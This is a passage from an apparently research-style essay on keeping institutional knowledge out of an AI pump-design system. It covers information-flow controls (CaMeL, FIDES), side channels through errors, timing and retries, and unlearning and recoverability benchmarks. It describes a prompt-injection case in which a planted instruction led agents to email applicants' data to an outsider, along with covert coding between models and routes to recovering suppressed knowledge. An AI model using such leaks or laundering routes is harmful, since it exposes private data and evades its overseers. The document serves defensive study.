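Others leave the decision to a model. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), a separate model call compares a proposed output with the protected records and allows it only if the two are unrelated in meaning. *GIF* (2026) estimates how strongly labelled words in a model's context influenced its output, and a separate component decides whether to release that output. The estimate could help an auditor find out whether a price had affected a design, but the design model would already have read the price.

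Error messages can bypass the limits of a typed reply. If the purchasing system fails and the software passes on the error message "approval pending, R. Marsh on leave until 4 May", the design model learns more from that one failure than from dozens of successful calls. The software should send the details to an engineer and return one of the three words to the model. Adding a fourth word, "error", would raise the limit to two bits per call.

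A refusal can also give the planner information. When a FIDES policy blocks a call, the software notifies the planner so it can try something else. CaMeL retries programs that fail, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), by Garby, Gordon and Sands, identifies this as a leak, because whether a policy blocks a program can depend on the hidden data. With enough retries, a planner could work out a value it isn't allowed to see. The version Peters-Gill and colleagues built doesn't retry, which prevents this leak but probably leaves some tasks unfinished.

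The delay before an answer also carries information if the tool responds at once for parts in stock but takes days when a committee has to meet. A design model that could distinguish eight lengths of delay would receive up to log₂(3 × 8) ≈ 4.6 bits per call, nearly three times as much as from the words alone. A language model has no built-in clock, so the developer can remove much of this timing information by deleting timestamps from the context and from the output of other tools. The software could also hold every answer until a fixed time each day, but engineers might not want to wait that long to learn that a part is in stock.

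The list of available tools can give the model information before it calls any of them. If a tender form appears only when a pump costs more than £50,000, its appearance reveals the threshold. The timing of requests to the design model can also reveal information. If a coordinator requests a second design only when the committee has refused the first, the second request reveals the refusal, even if both requests contain only flow rates and pressures.

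FIDES offers no guarantee against leaks of this kind. Costa and colleagues chose explicit secrecy, a weaker property than noninterference. It covers data that the agent passes on directly but not what an observer could infer from the order of its tool calls. They considered noninterference too restrictive because it would hardly let an agent that had read anything secret use a tool with publicly visible effects. *The LLMbda Calculus* counters that leaks through an agent's choice of actions can be efficient, and proves a form of noninterference for every agent that its programming language can express. According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, CaMeL's software also misses some implicit flows, particularly when a program skips an instruction because of a hidden value, as with Denning's flag that stays at 0.

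A developer can get close to noninterference by making the flow of information one-way. The coordinator always requests five designs, ranging from the cheapest materials to the most durable, and never sends the design model anything about prices, approvals or which design the utility bought. If each design independently had an even chance of being affordable, all five would be too expensive only about 3% of the time. The utility pays for four unused designs on every project, and the model gets no information about which kinds of pump its client prefers.

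### A second model that reads on the first one's behalf

The procurement tool needs a reader that can turn a supplier's letter into one of three words. A supplier might write that it has a casting in stock but can't accept orders until the utility renews its framework agreement. The reader has to understand what a framework agreement is to answer "delayed". The design model can work without this institutional knowledge only because another model has it in its weights and has the letter in its context.

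The arrangement moves the knowledge to another part of the system. This could still be worthwhile for the audit argument, because a design model that has never encountered the committee can't shape a pump to please it, as long as the rest of the system doesn't select designs by whether the committee approves them. The arrangement does much less to stop the whole system from acting through institutions. A coordinator that knows procurement law and can place orders can split a purchase to avoid a tender, however little the design model knows.

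The reader and the design model also have to be different models. The CaMeL tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues used one model for both, which makes sense when the aim is to block hostile instructions. In a domain-restricted system, though, this would give the design model all the reader's trained knowledge before the first letter arrived. The reader can be small, since reading a letter is easier than writing a plan, and Willison points out that a small model could run on the user's own machine.

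In CaMeL and FIDES, the model that reads untrusted data has no tools. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets that model use tools and relies on labels to restrict what it does after reading the data. This makes the model more useful, but it also gives one component both institutional knowledge and the means to use it, which a developer of a domain-restricted system would want to avoid.

Information can leak wherever one model writes instructions for another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. The coordinating agent treated the database's contents as untrusted data. But it then included a summary of them in its request to a messaging agent, which treated the request as a trusted instruction and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers call this boundary laundering.

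A coordinator could launder institutional knowledge in the same way. If it read the committee's minutes and then asked the design model for "a pump that costs less than £48,000", the price would reach the model as part of an ordinary request. Multi-CaMeL, the researchers' remedy, splits every request into a written instruction and a set of hidden variables, and blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In their tests, it lowered the share of successful attacks from 0.2% to zero, but it also lowered the share of industrial tasks completed by another 3.2 percentage points on average. In the pump system, it would stop the coordinator from quoting the price, but it would also block legitimate instructions based on tool results, such as one that includes a flow rate from a sensor. The developer would need a separate rule to allow these.

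A typed reply limits how much the reader can leak, whether by mistake or deliberately. Even if the reader and the design model used a code in which "delayed" followed by "available" stood for a particular approver, the reader couldn't send more than 1.6 bits per call. Free text between the two models could carry far more.

Sometimes the developer can do without a reader. If the supplier's system already records stock as a number and delivery as a date, a few lines of ordinary code can choose among the three words. An auditor can read those lines and see which records affect the answer, which nobody can yet do reliably from a language model's weights. A person or a model would still have to interpret the letter about the framework agreement.

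## How to test whether a whole system lacks the knowledge

If a separate reader interprets suppliers' letters for the pump-design model, a tester who questions only the design model will find no knowledge of framework agreements, even though the system deals with them every day. A tester can also wrongly conclude that a system with just one model lacks a fact, because a fact missing from the model's weights may be in the system's memory or available through search.

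Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, measured how large the difference can be between a model alone and the same model with tools. They used unlearning to suppress what a 4-billion-parameter model knew about the Harry Potter books and, separately, about 100 famous people. Then they gave the model tools such as web search. They scored it on how much of the correct answer's wording it produced.

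| Forgotten subject | Original model, alone | Unlearned model, alone | Unlearned model, with tools | Original model, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter books | 37.9 | 9.7 | 29.8 | 43.3 |
| Famous people | 57.7 | 44.6 | 68.6 | 74.6 |

The unlearned model with tools did better on famous people than the original model did from memory. Unlearned models also tended to call tools more often on the forgotten subjects, so removing knowledge from the weights can make a model more likely to search for it.

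The effect of unlearning also depended on how the questions were worded. The model's score on direct questions about the famous people fell from 55.2 to 27.5, but its score on questions phrased to get around the unlearning fell only from 60.9 to 54.8.

Chen and colleagues then trained the model not to look for the forgotten subjects, which cut its score on famous people from 68.6 to 47.5 when it had tools. A model trained this way may score low because it is reluctant to search, not because it is unable to find the answer. The researchers caution that the training may not carry over to unfamiliar tools, so a tester would have to repeat the test whenever the operator added a tool.

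### Recoverability

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, define a measure for the whole system. The recoverability of some target knowledge from a system A is

Rec(A) = sup over c ∈ C and α ∈ P of E[S(τ(x; c, α))], with x drawn from Q

| Symbol | Meaning | Example for the pump-design assistant |
|---|---|---|
| A | The model, its memory, its tools and the policy that decides when to use them | The assistant as the utility runs it |
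| Q and x | A collection of questions about the target knowledge, and one question from it | "Who approves pumps at Mill Lane?" |
| C and c | The conditions under test, and one of them | The model with its saved notes but no search |
| P and α | The permitted ways of prompting the system and using its tools, and one of them | Asking it to fill in the approver's name on a form |
| τ | The full record of one run, including searches, memory changes and the answer | A search of the minutes, followed by a name |
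| S | A score for how much of the target knowledge appears in that record | 1 for the right name, 0 for a wrong one |
| E | The average over the questions | The share of approvers it names correctly |
| sup | The least upper bound, which for a finite list is the highest value | The result under the most revealing condition and prompt |

Suppose the assistant answers 3% of the questions on its own, 5% with its notes and 80% when it can search the maintenance files. Its recoverability is 80%, the highest of the three figures. This is the right measure for safety, rather than the average of 29%, because the assistant needs only one route to the knowledge.

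A system that answers nothing has a recoverability of zero, so Lin and colleagues also require that its performance on other knowledge fall by no more than a set amount.

Nobody can try every prompt, so the best score found is a lower bound on the system's best possible score, if the scores are exact. But when scores are noisy, the highest of many tends to be too high. On 200 four-choice questions, guessing scores 25% on average, with a standard error of about 3 points. The best of 20 prompts would average about 31% even if the system knew nothing, assuming the errors were independent. A tester can avoid this bias by choosing the best prompt on one set of questions and reporting its score on another.

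### The Agent Unlearning Benchmark

Lin and colleagues' benchmark has 20 questions about each of 200 fictitious authors. They took two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, that had learned about all the authors, and used three unlearning methods to remove knowledge of ten authors. GD makes the model worse at predicting the unwanted answers while training it on the others. KL also makes the model worse at predicting the unwanted answers, but keeps its other predictions close to the original model's. NPO trains the model to avoid the unwanted answers.

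They then added a memory, whose records the software placed in the prompt, and a tool for searching 800 web pages stored offline. The table gives scores on the forgotten authors. Before unlearning, Llama scored 49.8% and Qwen 43.6%. The table's last column applies the definition of recoverability to the four conditions.

| Model and method | Alone | With memory | With search | With both | Highest |
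|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GD | 43.5% | 44.7% | 16.4% | 18.8% | 44.7% |
| Llama, KL | 47.9% | 45.9% | 16.9% | 19.1% | 47.9% |
| Llama, NPO | 27.0% | 32.1% | 14.5% | 15.8% | 32.1% |
| Qwen, GD | 20.9% | 22.0% | 4.1% | 14.5% | 22.0% |
| Qwen, KL | 16.8% | 30.1% | 14.9% | 36.9% | 36.9% |
| Qwen, NPO | 21.9% | 27.5% | 10.7% | 18.3% | 27.5% |

Memory raised the score in five of the six cases. Among the Qwen models, KL seemed to forget the most when tested alone, but it recovered the most as a complete agent. In the other five cases, testing only the complete agent would have underestimated recoverability.

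Search lowered the average score on forgotten authors from 29.7% to 12.9%, but this doesn't show better forgetting, because search also lowered the average on authors the models were meant to remember, from 34.9% to 17.3%. With search available, one Qwen model returned an empty answer to 58% of the questions about forgotten authors. The Llama models did answer, and two of them used the tool 96% of the time. Lin and colleagues suggest that the retrieved text may have conflicted with the changes unlearning had made to the weights.

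It is unclear what the memory contained. Lin and colleagues write that memory restores access to the forgotten knowledge, and they describe an offline web with records for all 200 authors. But in a figure caption, they write that neither the memory nor the web pages held any record of the forgotten authors.

The scores fit the caption better, at least for the memory. It raised the average on remembered authors by 21.9 points but on forgotten ones by only 4.0, and the gains should have been closer if it had held records of both. Records about other authors could still have helped with the forgotten ones by showing the model what a typical answer looks like, or by drawing out facts that unlearning had left in the weights. But one published answer suggests that the memory did hold records of forgotten authors, because with memory the model correctly gave the profession of a forgotten author's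 mother, which it had omitted when working alone. The paper doesn't settle whether the memory held such records. The repair depends on this, since deleting records won't help if the fact is still in the weights. A tester should therefore search the memory and documents for the target facts before running any questions.

The scoring adds to the uncertainty. Lin and colleagues counted the words an answer shared with the reference answer, so a wrong answer in the right style earned some credit. One answer described the childhood of a different author and scored 16.9%, about the same as the Qwen KL model's average when working alone. Testing a model that had never learned about the ten authors would show what score to expect without the knowledge. Lin and colleagues describe such a reference system, but their main comparison doesn't include it.

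### Knowledge that enters before deployment

These models all learned the facts first and then had them suppressed. A developer who filters the training data expects the model to lack the knowledge from the start, but some of it can still get in, as it has with vintage models.

An earlier, smaller version of talkie-1930 identified Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed New Deal laws, despite its 1930 cutoff. Levine and colleagues report that the full model can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Much of this is institutional knowledge, and it got past a filter designed to reject documents containing phrases from after the cutoff.

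Such knowledge can enter through a modern document with the wrong date, or through a recent introduction or footnote in an old book. Levine and colleagues also found that newer transcription software tends to insert modern facts into old pages. A model that rewrites engineering papers to remove references to institutions could also add its own knowledge.

Luo and colleagues built a test of knowledge cutoffs for TypewriterLM, their model with a 1913 cutoff, using 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines. The test first measures how poorly a model predicts a description of each event, using the training loss, expressed in bits per byte of text.

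TypewriterLM's average rose from 1.24 for events up to its cutoff to 1.60 for later ones. This is good evidence that the model lacks most later history, but an average can hide a few leaked facts, so Luo and colleagues also asked directly about 1,744 of the events. The strict standard required a model to give the right year and a correct detail that was not in the question, while the looser standard required only a correct detail.

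| Model | Before cutoff, strict | Before cutoff, loose | After cutoff, strict | After cutoff, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930, instruction-tuned | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, best version before cutoff (strict) | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM, cutoff 1875 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

TimeCapsuleLLM's zeros on events after its cutoff are very weak evidence that it lacks knowledge of them, because it could hardly answer questions about earlier events either. A test of the pump-design assistant likewise needs questions on subjects it is supposed to cover. Even a score of 0.0% does not prove that talkie lacks later knowledge, because in an earlier run it gave the right year for the New Deal and described its start.

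Luo and colleagues traced two leaks to publications that their software had dated by the first year of the series. One was an official report on mineral resources that began in 1882 and whose later volumes mention the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918. The other was the journal of the US House of Representatives, which began in 1789 and later covers the Civil Rights Act of 1964. A developer who approved an engineering journal by its title could make the same mistake if some issues contained tender notices.

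*Lüshi-1840* describes a worse failure in the first version of its Classical Chinese model, which used books dated by the first dynasty name in their opening lines. The software mistook the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, for the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. After the developer rebuilt the collection, the names and phrases used to clean it had almost disappeared, but this mainly confirmed that the cleaning rules had run. A search for other signs of late text found at least four books that were probably too recent, and 2,741 notes by a 1924 editor in a single medical classic.

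The developer then compared the model's surprise at histories compiled after 1840 with a modern model's. The ratio of the first to the second was 1.38 times as high for events after 1840 as for events up to 1820, whereas for ordinary modern models it was nearly the same in both periods. In a set of smaller models, adding later court records and books, which increased the training text by only 2.7%, lowered this figure from 1.33 to 1.16. The test therefore responds to a missing body of sources, but neither it nor the paper's other tests detected the late material that the developer knew remained in the training data. A developer of a domain-restricted system needs to inspect the training data as well as test the model.

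### A test with invented institutions

No published study appears to have tested a whole system for institutional knowledge, but a developer could build such a test from these methods. It would start with an institution that no model can have read about, such as a fictional Ostrel Water Board that sends any purchase above 7,300 crowns to a panel that sits every 12 days. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) describes a simple precaution, which is to search the web for every made-up name and check that nothing matches. *FictionalQA* (2025) also uses invented facts, to study contamination under controlled conditions.

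Ostrel's rules should have new details but use ordinary concepts. If they were too strange, a model with full institutional training would do nearly as badly as the restricted one, and the test results wouldn't distinguish them.

*SynthWorlds* (2025) pairs documents about real things with matching documents about invented ones, to measure how much stored facts contribute to a model's answers. The tester could write each question in both versions and add planning tasks:

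| Task | Example |
|---|---|
| Closed-book, real | Above what price does a named British utility have to invite tenders? |
| Closed-book, invented | Above what price does an Ostrel purchase go to the panel? |
| Open-book, invented | The same question, with Ostrel's rulebook supplied |
| Planning with every rule supplied | Get a pump to the site within 20 days, when the better model costs 7,900 crowns and takes ten days to arrive |
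| Planning with something left unsaid | The same task, when the officer who signs orders is on leave |
| Physical planning | A puzzle with the same structure, in which a vessel above 7.3 bar has to wait for a valve that opens every 12 minutes |

If the panel next sits in 12 days, the better pump would arrive on day 22, so the assistant should choose one below 7,300 crowns. It can work this out from the rulebook by arithmetic. The officer's absence is harder to handle, because the assistant has to think of asking for a deputy, which the rulebook doesn't mention. The physical puzzle tests whether a failure comes from missing institutional concepts or from poor planning.

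Testers should give the same test, memory and tools to an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered text, such as the web-trained twin listed in talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*.

The tester also needs to know what score a system would get without the knowledge, which may be above chance. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, asked models whether the US economy had grown by more than 2% in a given quarter, giving them only the date. One model whose training ended in 2011 scored an AUROC of 0.60 on later quarters, where guessing should give 0.5, because its answering tendencies happened to match the period. Similarly, a model could score above chance on questions about spending limits because it tends to choose certain numbers. Both models' closed-book scores on Ostrel, measured before either sees the rulebook, show how much such tendencies affect the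 results.

A tester who only asked questions would miss a system that used the limit without mentioning it. The tester could also send the same engineering requests twice, changing only the panel's limit in Ostrel's files, from 7,300 crowns to 4,100. If the prices of the designs fell, the limit must be affecting the designs somehow.

The assistant should then work for a simulated Ostrel for several weeks and take the test again. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, ran agents with fixed weights for 50 to 200 sessions and questioned them along the way without letting the questions change their memories. They were studying what agents lose, but their method would also work for what agents learn. They replaced the agent's memory search with a perfect one to tell whether a fact was missing from memory or the search had failed to find it. If the pump-design assistant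 scored badly with its own search but well with a perfect one, its memory would already contain the limit, and a routine software upgrade could let the assistant find it.

| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| On real institutions, the restricted model scores no better than an ignorant one, but the unfiltered model does | Filtering removed specific facts from the weights |
| Both models do well once they have the rulebook | The restricted model can look up rules, as the *Deep Ignorance* open-book test would suggest |
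| Only the unfiltered model thinks of the deputy, and both solve the physical puzzle | The restricted model lacks a general concept that the rulebook didn't supply |
| Both models plan equally well | With these documents, filtering no longer limits planning |
| Both models fail the physical puzzle | The models are too weak for the planning tasks to show anything about institutions |
| The restricted system's closed-book score on Ostrel rises after several weeks | The system learned the rules from its work, and if wiping the memory reverses the rise, they were stored there |
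| Prices follow the hidden limit although the system fails every question about it | Institutional information influences the designs, whatever the model can state |

Finding no difference would mean little if the test were too small. Arunkumar and colleagues also checked whether remembered outcomes improved forecasts of economic growth, but with their data they could reliably detect only improvements of at least about 9% to 13%, which is larger than any they estimated. If the models solve about half of the planning tasks, 50 separate tasks per model would be enough to reliably detect only a gap of about 28 percentage points or more. Detecting a 10-point gap would take about 400 tasks per model.
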